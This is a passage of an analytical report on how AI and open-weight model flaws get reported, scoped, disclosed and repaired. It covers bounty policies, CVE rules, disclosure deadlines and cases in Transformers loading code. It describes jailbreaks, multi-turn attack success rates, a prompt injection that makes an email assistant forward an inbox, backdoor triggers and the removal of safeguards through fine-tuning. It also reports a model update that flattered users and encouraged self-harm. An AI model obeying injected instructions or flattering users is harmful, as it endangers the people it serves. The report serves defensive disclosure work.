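Of the AI vulnerabilities, 72% had a severity rating of high or critical, compared with 25% of those in the US National Vulnerability Database for 2022. The most common type was path traversal (11.3%), in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Next were faulty access control (7.6%) and denial of service (5.9%), and the other two in the top five were command injection and cross-site scripting. All five are familiar from ordinary software, so the results offer little evidence about jailbreaks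 or other learned behaviour.

Review took 85.7 days on average, and between one and three months for 81.5% of the vulnerabilities. The average is close to the 90 days that companies commonly expect. Review was slower than for non-AI projects.

The widest gap was in the share of vulnerabilities that developers had fixed, which was 50.5% for AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating and 99.7% for non-AI ones. Ayala and Garcia attribute this to the difficulty of patching AI software. Time may also explain part of the gap, since every non-AI report was at least 16 months old when the collection ended, while some of the AI reports were recent.

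Of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, 44.4% were missing from the National Vulnerability Database. Many projects rely on that database for alerts, so users may not have heard about these flaws.

A huntr report differs from an open thread mainly in that it goes to someone who has to decide whether it is valid. It also has dates, a type of flaw and often a severity rating, so Ayala and Garcia could calculate review times and repair rates. A thread may be a question, a crash log or a complaint, and it can stay open for years without anyone deciding whether the problem is real. Nguyen and colleagues therefore needed a classifier to find the relevant threads.

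These samples cannot show whether payment caused the higher severity and clearer outcomes on huntr. huntr combines payment with a structured form and a review process, and any of the three could improve the reports. It also covers different projects and attracts people searching for serious vulnerabilities in code to earn a bounty, whereas someone whose model won't load would open a repository thread instead. Comparing AI and non-AI reports within huntr doesn't isolate the effect of payment either, because both came through a bounty programme. A better test would take projects that already had the same form and reviewers and add payment to only some of them.

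### Flaws that leave no public thread

This kind of data does not include private reports, which can stay unpublished for a long time. On 4 November 2024, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and publishes vulnerability research, sent a bounty programme a report on a flaw in Hugging Face's code for loading Transformer-XL, an older language model. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), a malicious model file could run an attacker's code. This notice was published on 18 December 2025, more than 13 months after the report. When Nguyen and colleagues chose their models in January 2025, at least two organisations knew about the flaw, but it would not have appeared in any public thread the researchers collected.

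Developers can also release a fix well before the flaw is publicly described. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in a model's configuration file could run code even when the user had forbidden it. The flaw affected people who had also installed a particular add-on. Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March 2026, and Underhill's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026) reported Pluto's disclosure as news on 5 June.

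Some threads later disappear because an owner hides a comment or deletes a whole repository. Owners have particular reason to hide working jailbreaks, so a researcher who collects threads afterwards will find a disproportionate share of harmless ones.

Other flaws are never reported by a person. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's automated scans had flagged, mostly for dangers in the files or the model's structure. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in the code of at least one open-source project on GitHub. One small text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. These figures suggest that many users don't notice public warnings or don't act on them, although a flag can be wrong and a project may have adopted the model before the flag appeared.

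Scanners of this kind check files and code. They cannot detect behavioural flaws, such as a model giving the wrong dose of a painkiller, so there is no similar count of unreported behavioural flaws.

Many jailbreaks are made public outside model repositories. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 and invited researchers to submit new risks in a $500,000 challenge. On 6 August, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the models would give instructions for making drugs, weapons and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) noted that Pliny had published the findings instead of submitting them privately to OpenAI. Anyone counting reports on the models' Hugging Face pages would miss this one unless somebody had copied it there.

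## Which model flaws developers accept as vulnerabilities

Someone has to decide whether a reported flaw counts as a vulnerability before a developer can assess how serious it is. For a language model, that decision depends largely on where the flaw is. It may be in the model's files and the code that loads them, in behaviour the model learned during training, or in a service that someone has built around the model.

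### Files, learned behaviour and services

| Layer | Example | Who can reproduce it | Who can fix it | Do software rules fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and loading code | A pickle file that runs hidden code when opened | Anyone who downloads the file | The repository's owner, or the maintainer of the loading library | Yes |
| Learned behaviour | A phrase that makes the model write malware | Anyone with the same weights and settings, though perhaps only in some attempts | The developer, or anyone else able to retrain the model; a deployer can filter the output | Poorly |
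| Service or application | A chatbot that shows one customer another's records | People with access to the service | The company that runs it | Yes |

Flaws in files and loading code are the easiest to judge, because a file either runs hidden code or it doesn't. Converting the file to a safe format removes the danger, so NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, would give any CVE number to the software that opens the file rather than to the model. The finder may still have to tell both the repository's owner, who can replace the file, and the library's maintainer, who is the only one able to stop the software from opening others like it.

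The ordinary rules also cover flaws in a service, provided the report goes to whoever runs the service. A model developer cannot see the logs of a chatbot that someone else runs or change who may log in to it. ABEJA both publishes weights and hosts models for customers, so it would have to work out which role a report concerns.

A model's learned behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's safety bounty requires text that hijacks an AI agent to succeed at least half of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. A jailbreak that works three times in a hundred would not meet that threshold. But someone who has downloaded a model can run it a hundred times for almost nothing, so a low success rate is less reassuring with open weights.

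Some attacks involve more than one layer. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that an ordinary software flaw can give an attacker a way to manipulate the model, and that a manipulated model can make an ordinary breach worse. For example, an email assistant might read a message with a hidden instruction and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model follows the instruction because of its training, and the email program lets it send messages without asking the user. The model's developer could train it to resist such instructions, but that might not work. The program's maker could require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, which would be quicker and probably more dependable.

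### What 264 AI companies put in their rules

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined which flaws companies accept as vulnerabilities in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They took 264 AI vendors from nine product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for corporate buyers. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file, searched the large bounty platforms and the web, and checked its website.

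Roughly 60% of the AI vendors sampled in one study offered no bug bounty. The study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). Another 16% had a disclosure programme that paid nothing, and 21 vendors (8%) gave only an email address or something similar.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. The researchers divided the passages about AI into 422 pieces and labelled each one by its content. To check the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 pieces and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.816. They also compared archived versions of the rules and found 205 changes about AI. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

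Across all the rules, the researchers counted 140 mentions of particular AI flaws, 94 of them in scope and 46 out of scope. These are the kinds that matter most here:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
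| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept a flaw when they can describe it as a breach of ordinary security, such as one customer reading another's files. They are much less willing to accept complaints about what the model writes. Piao and colleagues give different percentages for harmful output and hallucination in different parts of their paper, so the counts are safer to rely on.

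The counts are so small that three or four companies could change the overall result for jailbreaks by rewriting their rules. The counts also reflect what companies promised in advance, and staff may treat an actual report more or less generously.

Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the finder could not show enough impact, and seven excluded some because the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that results were hard to reproduce, and four objected that the risk was low. Two, including OpenAI, wrote that they could not patch the flaw directly.

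An outsider can check whether a result is reproducible, but it is much harder to argue with a developer about what behaviour it expected. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an article in The Atlantic about a supposed jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model had refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when testers asked it to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the White House's report on the case, called this "the model working as intended". But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that an alleged jailbreak, apparently this one, led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch.

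### Companies that invite AI reports, and companies that don't mention them

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 of them proactive because these vendors tell finders what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face, encourage finders to report AI flaws and explain in some detail which reports they want. Another 29 add AI products or the names of attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, keep AI problems out of the main programme and send them to a separate channel without rewards.

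A separate channel is useful only if somebody reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, to xAI's safety address. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The largest group, 115 vendors, does not mention AI in its policies. Some probably accept reports of AI flaws under their general rules. For example, the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Of the 115 vendors, 49 use a bounty platform that has added AI categories to its submission form. A finder can select "prompt injection" there without knowing whether the company wants such reports.

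Of the other 103 vendors, which the researchers call restrictive, only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. The remaining 96 have no reporting channel. The label "restrictive" makes the group sound more hostile to AI research than it is, since a young company that has never published a security contact may have no view on jailbreaks.

The researchers found 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI flaws, and most paid at least as much for these flaws as for comparable ordinary vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same prices for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one. But these companies had already chosen to accept some AI flaws, so their prices are weak evidence of how companies value the jailbreaks and hallucinations they exclude.

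The study covers policies up to August 2025, and several large companies have changed theirs since. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the program covers flaws including data theft, model theft and "rogue actions". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google seems to have sorted flaws by their consequences, so a prompt injection that leads to stolen data presumably still qualifies as data theft.

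OpenAI opened a safety bounty for risks that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It says it still rejects jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. Anthropic began to accept jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks, but does not pay for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded jailbreaks. In a new count, the ratio of developers that accept jailbreaks to those that don't would probably be somewhat higher than three to eight, at least among the largest companies.

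### Accepted flaws and reported harm

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving companies in their sample. The incidents, dated up to the end of 2024, came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, and misinformation accounted for 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

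Companies were also slow to recognise some technical attacks. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put extraction in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Asana, which makes project-management software, said in 2020 that it would consider reports of it.

The mismatch with incidents is suggestive at best. The database relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot that invents a scandal about a politician is much more newsworthy than a quietly repaired access flaw. Companies may also deal with harmful content through their own testing and monitoring, which the researchers could not see. Still, vulnerability programmes usually do not cover AI harms like the ones in the news.

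### What is left once the weights are public

None of these figures is specific to open-weight developers. The sample includes DeepSeek, Meta and Google, which all publish weights, but the researchers did not separate such companies from those that keep their models private. A volunteer or small laboratory that sells nothing would not appear on Gartner's lists. The closest category, model providers, did better than the sample as a whole, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel.

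The scope counts are nevertheless awkward for open weights, because the flaws that companies accept most readily are mostly ones that a released model cannot have. Model extraction is the clearest example. Google said it accepted extraction reports because a model's design and weights can be "sensitive intellectual property", but nobody needs to extract weights that the developer has already put on Hugging Face. Stealing an unreleased model from the company's servers would still be serious, but it would be a breach of the company's systems rather than a flaw in the published model.

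Unauthorised actions and access to other people's data were in scope 17 times and never out of scope. Both require accounts, permissions or stored records, which belong to whoever runs a service and are not in a model repository's files. If a bank's chatbot runs on Qwen and leaks account balances, the bank has to repair the chatbot, whether or not Qwen's developers accept the report.

Prompt injection reports also fall partly to the deployer. Piao and colleagues quote a rule that accepts an AI flaw only when the model's output changes "the state of a victim's account or data". Someone who tests weights on her own laptop has no victim, so she would have to find a product built on the model and show the harm there. The product's maker is then the natural person to tell.

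The developer is left with flaws in its files, its loading code and the behaviour of the weights. Jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucination were in scope 14 times in total and out of scope 26 times. An open-weight developer who copied the usual corporate rules would therefore accept reports about a few loading scripts and reject most of what people are likely to find in the model itself.

Two kinds of learned flaw, backdoors and memorised private data, are easier to accept as vulnerabilities. Someone creates a backdoor by tampering with the training so that a secret trigger changes the model's behaviour. Inference attacks, which reveal what a model's training data contained, were in scope for vendors four times and out of scope once. NVIDIA recommends limiting such leaks through the surrounding system, for instance by monitoring queries. That works for a hosted model, but the developer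 can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer and would have to deal with the private data before release.

Even the alternative channels are designed for hosted products. Google asks people to report unsafe content through the feedback button in its products because the button records the user's context and the model version (*How we’re securing the AI frontier*). Someone who runs Gemma on a laptop has no such button and has to supply those details another way.

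### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

Security researchers were debating how to handle flaws in machine learning before chatbots became popular. In 2021, staff at the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, asked in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* what would happen if these flaws received CVE numbers. The same year, Grotto and Dempsey argued in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* for applying existing disclosure policies to machine learning.

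On one view, whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends only on its result. A command that leaks customer data is a vulnerability whether the attacker typed it into a database or a chatbot, so a company needs no special policy for chatbots. The scope counts fit this view, since companies accept AI flaws most consistently when they define them by the security rule that the attacker broke. Piao and colleagues add that most vendors seem to hold this view, because 82% have no rules specific to AI. That is weak support, since more than a third of the sample has no rules at all and many of the others may never have considered the question.

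NVIDIA goes further and argues that a model's weights should almost never receive a CVE number. It compares the model to a database behind a badly written website. If an attacker extracts secrets through the website, the database has worked as designed, and the fault lies with the website for passing on the attacker's query. Likewise, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model is only computing outputs from its parameters, and the application should have caught the request. NVIDIA also objects that all models are open to the same families of attack, so users could not act on a CVE number for one of them. It makes a possible exception for deliberate backdoors, because these belong to specific weight files that people can identify and avoid. The CVE programme's AI working group similarly told the CVE Board that most issues occur in applications of AI models and not in the models.

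The comparison with a database works well for a bank's chatbot but less well for a person who downloads a model and types into it directly, since there may be no application to catch problems. It also makes every deployer responsible for guarding against a weakness that may be known only to the developer.

NVIDIA's position is also stricter than the current CVE rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid organisations to assign or refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. NVIDIA describes CVE numbers as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the programme wants numbers for vulnerabilities "whether or not a Fix is available". Backdoored products may qualify, as may problems that arise because society's expectations have changed, which is how Sidhpurwala and colleagues described safety hazards.

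Most jailbreaks would probably still not qualify as vulnerabilities. The programme advises against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" protection as a vulnerability, unless the protection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. It does not mention a model's trained refusals, but they fit the description well. However, a developer could decide that a jailbreak of its own model is a vulnerability, because the programme tells the organisations that issue numbers to agree when a supplier decides that its product has one. Those organisations should also issue a number when they cannot reach a clear decision.

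The other view is that these categories leave out too much. *Securing AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared flaws in machine learning with ordinary software flaws. It found that patches for machine learning often fix only part of the flaw and make the system perform worse, and that some vendors cannot or will not patch at all. CSET concluded that more of the work would fall to users, so disclosures should inform them as well as the vendor. That advice suits open-weight models well, since deployers hold their own copies. CSET also thought that attacks on machine learning were too brittle to do much damage outside the laboratory. This view has held up poorly, given that Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Russian cybercriminals using jailbreaks.

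The 2024 paper *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, two of whom worked at Hugging Face, proposed a separate process for algorithmic flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues agree with NVIDIA that one attack often works on many models, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion and see this as a reason to build better ways of passing reports between developers.

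The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute took a position between the two in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They suggested that bounties for safeguard bypasses could reduce risk much as vulnerability disclosure does for software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. This approach would extend the existing disclosure procedure to more kinds of flaws.

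Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "vulnerability". The outcome-based view covers a chatbot that leaks data or a malicious file, but not a model that gives the wrong painkiller dose, because no attacker is involved and nobody has broken a security rule. A developer can agree with NVIDIA that this error should not get a CVE number and still give people somewhere to report it, but the developer would have no way to rank the reports.

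### A draft scale for jailbreaks

By August 2026, Anthropic had published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points and add the scores to set the level:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
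- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the review stops and the level is 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output today scores 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

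Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that nobody can mitigate the jailbreak soon.

Anthropic wrote the scale with its own hosted model in mind, and open weights can either lower or raise the score. Anyone with the weights can try to train a version that refuses less, as the volunteer behind *vicuna-13b-free* did. If a copy without refusals is already on Hugging Face, a new jailbreak of the original arguably gives attackers nothing new and would score 0. If no such copy exists, one reason to raise the score is that the developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

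The student's malware phrase would also score differently depending on how she reported it. A technique gets 0 for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is already public, so posting the phrase in the Community tab would raise its severity score.

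## Private notice, deadlines and repair when the weights are already public

People who find software vulnerabilities report them privately at first so that fewer attackers know about them, which is also why Anthropic's scale treats confidential jailbreaks more favourably. Their silence helps only if the developer and users can use the time well, which for software usually means that the developer writes a patch and users install it. Both steps are harder with a model whose weights thousands of people already have.

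### How long finders wait before publishing

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, explains why it stopped letting vendors choose the publication date. Its researchers had done so for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so a slow fix was dangerous even if the finder told nobody else.

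Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it publishes the details. By July 2025 it had set that deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch. It also publishes the details of any vulnerability that a vendor declines to fix. Under that rule, a finder would have no reason to keep a jailbreak secret once the developer had declined to fix it.

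Other finders set different limits. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* normally gives vendors 120 days, but as little as 30 when an earlier patch for a critical flaw was faulty and attacks have begun or are imminent. If a vendor never replies, Zero Day Initiative may publish 15 business days after first contacting them.

Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a replacement on 13 November, arguing that attackers with language models can work out a vulnerability from its patch almost at once, so the extra month only creates "a false sense of secrecy". The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026,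 *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

OpenAI had considered the same trend a year earlier and made the opposite choice. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left deadlines "open-ended by default" for flaws the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix properly. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, or the vendor doesn't answer or isn't making a reasonable effort.

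Recent cases favour the shorter deadlines. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes several collected by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with makers of Linux systems, but it lasted only hours because other people had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it before any of those makers had a patch ready. Anand chose these examples to argue for faster disclosure, but they show that a finder may have little control over whether a flaw stays secret. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that by October 2026 OpenAI was asking maintainers and researchers how long embargoes should last.

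An open-ended embargo would work particularly badly for flaws in a model's learned behaviour. OpenAI's approach depends on the vendor eventually finishing a repair. If a developer can only make a jailbreak less likely to work, the repair may never be complete, and the report could stay private indefinitely.

### Secrecy without logs

Open weights also make it harder to know whether a vulnerability is still secret. A company that hosts its own model can search its traffic for the student's malware phrase and end the embargo early if strangers start using it. The developer of an open-weight model gets no logs from downloaded copies. An attacker can test millions of phrases on such a copy, and the developer may learn that one worked only when somebody posts it.

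Project Zero defends publishing on the deadline even when no patch exists. It argues that its reports typically cover one part of an attack, so an attacker still has to do a lot of work to build the rest, and that a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. Both reasons are much weaker for a jailbreak phrase, which works as soon as someone pastes it into the model and may keep working for years on old copies.

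Keeping a jailbreak secret at first is easier to justify than keeping many software bugs secret, but there is less reason to expect the secrecy to lead to a fix.

### The GLM4 flaw in Transformers

The disclosure of one flaw in loading code went badly in December 2025, although the ordinary sequence should suit such flaws. GLM4 is a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Hugging Face's Transformers library did not properly check GLM4 weights before reading them, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The early dates below come from Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), and the later ones from MITRE's CVE record of the same name (2025) and *CVE-2025-14930* (2025), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

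| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | ZDI submits the flaw to a third-party bug bounty programme. |
| 10 December | The programme rejects the report as out of scope. |
| 11 December | Hugging Face closes the case as a duplicate of another report. |
| 12 December | ZDI tells Hugging Face that it will publish on 18 December. |
| 18 December | ZDI publishes the flaw as a "0Day", meaning that users have no patch. |
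| 23 December | The CVE record appears, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. |
| 26 December | CISA adds to the record that it knows of no exploitation. |
| 28 October 2026 | OSV updates its entry, which still names no fixed version. |

ZDI published nine days after its first report, although its usual deadline is 120 days. It doesn't explain why, but presumably it saw no point in waiting once the bounty programme had refused the report and Hugging Face had closed the case. However, Hugging Face closed it as a duplicate and may still have been working on a fix in response to the earlier report, in which case ZDI's notice also broke the first finder's embargo.

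A similar case suggests that no fix was coming. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers megatron_gpt2 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes the same type of flaw in the code for another model. ZDI submitted it to a bounty programme on 3 September 2025, and the programme rejected it as out of scope eight days later. ZDI replied that it would accept no reward and asked when the flaw would be fixed. It then emailed Hugging Face's security team, which confirmed on 14 October that it would make no changes. ZDI published this flaw too, on 18 December, 106 days after first reporting it.

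huntr's *huggingface / transformers*, a list of bounty reports from spring 2026, has dozens of entries about unsafe loading in the library's conversion scripts, which translate model files from one format to another. One concerns GLM4V, a related model. Reviewers marked most of them "informative" or "duplicate". Hugging Face may think that people should run these scripts only on files they already trust. That would be a defensible position, but users need to know about it, and neither label tells them.

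In both ZDI cases, the bounty programme decided only whether the report was in scope. Only Hugging Face could say whether Transformers needed a repair, so a finder who stops when the programme rejects the report may never find out.

Users received limited and inconsistent advice about GLM4. ZDI could suggest only that they "restrict interaction with the product". Red Hat, which sells Linux and other open-source software, gave more practical advice in *CVE-2025-14930*, telling customers to open GLM4 files only from trusted sources or inside an isolated sandbox. It also rated the flaw higher, at 8.8.

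The CVE record lists one affected version of Transformers, 4.57.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-218* (2025), an advisory for Python users, lists every version up to and including 4.57.1. Neither names a fixed version. Later versions may be safe, but users cannot tell from these notices.

### When the patch exists and people keep the old version

Hugging Face was much quicker to fix the flaw that let a model's configuration file run hidden code. Pluto Security submitted it to huntr on 23 February 2026, and the fixed version came out on 4 March, even though huntr's automated triage had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. Pluto's researchers tried again through GitHub's private form. When a maintainer warned them that the form might not have notified the right people, they also emailed Hugging Face.

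The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among other fixes, without a severity or a CVE number. The CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix. By then, anyone who read the code changes could have worked out the flaw, while ordinary users had little reason to upgrade quickly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an advisory published two days after the CVE record, finally advised users to upgrade to version 5.3.0.

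Pluto's download figures suggest that people were slow to upgrade. The fixed versions overtook the vulnerable ones only on 5 April, about a month after the release. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week. These figures count downloads, not running copies, and an automated system can download the same version many times a day. Pluto also sells security services and benefits from alarming figures. Even so, many systems were evidently still downloading vulnerable versions.

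Updating a library usually takes one command, but changing to new weights can mean downloading hundreds of gigabytes and retesting the whole product, because the new model may answer ordinary questions differently. Users therefore probably adopt repaired weights even more slowly than library updates, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Eight models that gave way over a long conversation

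When a vulnerability lies in a model's learned behaviour, the developer may have no fixed version to offer. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models and compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation.

For the single-message test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection. For the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, played the attacker and adapted each message to the previous reply. It pursued 96 harmful goals with five general strategies, usually over five to ten turns, and then judged whether each attack had succeeded.

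| Model | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, success rose from 13.1% to 64.2%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

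The ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's low figure to Google's attention to safety, but the Gemma model they tested has only about a billion parameters and may have been too weak to follow some harmful requests. The number of conversations is also unclear. Ninety-six goals and five strategies would require 480 conversations for each model, yet the paper reports 499 "across all models". Chang and colleagues warn that the automated judge may have made errors in both directions and that a repeat might produce different results.

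Cisco also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its researchers ran the tests with Cisco's own product and wrote that the findings should inform readers of "the value of professional AI security solutions". The large gap between the two tests' results is still believable, because someone who can rephrase a request after each refusal has many more chances to get an answer.

An embargo would probably have achieved little here. The general method was already well known, and no developer could have corrected it with a small patch. Most of the paper's recommendations, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, are for deployers, who could act on them only after publication. The paper also gives success rates without printing complete attack conversations, so deployers can learn which models need more protection without attackers getting much that is ready to use.

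The student's malware phrase calls for more caution because anyone who knows it can try the attack. She could publish the model's name and the success rate immediately but withhold the wording while deployers prepare.

### What a developer can repair

| Action | What it can achieve | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the loading code | Removes a definite bug | Systems with the old code, and derivatives that copied it |
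| Retrain the model | Makes the bad behaviour rarer | Reworded attacks, and every copy of the old weights |
| Publish a new version | Gives new users the better weights | Saved copies and derivative models |
| Supply a filter | Blocks known attacks wherever an operator runs it | Anyone who leaves the filter out or switches it off |
| Warn in the model card | Informs people who read the page | Earlier downloaders, and users of derivatives |
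| Withdraw the files | Stops new downloads from that page | Existing copies, copies on other sites and derivatives |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show the limits of a recall. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. It restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't recall the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

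Withdrawing the files can make it harder to warn people if the developer deletes the whole repository, because that also removes the model card, the discussion page and any incident notices of the kind ABEJA posts there. A developer who wants to stop downloads would do better to remove only the weights and leave the page up with an explanation.

Some users get a new version automatically, because a program that loads a model from Hugging Face by name may download the new files the next time it starts. The old files stay in use if the program specifies an exact revision or runs offline. Careful operators often specify an exact revision so that their product doesn't change without warning, but they then miss automatic repairs too.

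Retraining is also difficult. Casper and colleagues write that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, but this requires training from the beginning, so it is mostly an option for the next model. Several teams have greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats this way, but another team's attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to last best when it removes a whole technical field. It does less to keep a model refusing harmful requests, and most jailbreak reports concern failures to refuse.

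Users can also undo a repair. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training brought back harmful behaviour, even when the new training material was harmless. A company that fine-tunes the repaired model on its customer-service records could undo the repair without noticing. Other people remove the safeguards on purpose, and thousands of such models are already public. Casper and colleagues conclude that someone can remove any safeguard with enough training, so a developer can at most make removal slow and expensive.

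Makers of derivative models add another delay. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap" in software, the period when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product haven't yet passed it on. He was writing about phone chips and their drivers, but the volunteer who compressed the student's model is in the same position. Her copy won't change until she compresses the new weights and uploads them. Someone who fine-tuned the old weights would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Many of these people will have moved on to other projects.

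### Counting the copies that remain exposed

A simple calculation helps to compare these options. Suppose that *N* copies of a model are running, that a share *a* of them adopt the fix, and that the operators of a share *m* of the rest protect their copies in some other way, such as with a filter. The number still exposed is:

N × (1 − a) × (1 − m)

As a hypothetical example, if users apply the fix to 20% of 10,000 copies, 8,000 keep the old weights. If half of those have other protection, 4,000 remain exposed.

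Public notice should raise *m*, because operators can't guard against a vulnerability they have never heard of, but it also alerts attackers to it. We can weigh the two effects by multiplying the number of exposed copies by the chance that someone attacks each one in the following month. The table keeps *a* at 20% throughout.

| Who knows | Share with other protection (*m*) | Copies exposed | Chance of attack | Expected attacks |
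|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder and developer | 10% | 7,200 | 1% | 72 |
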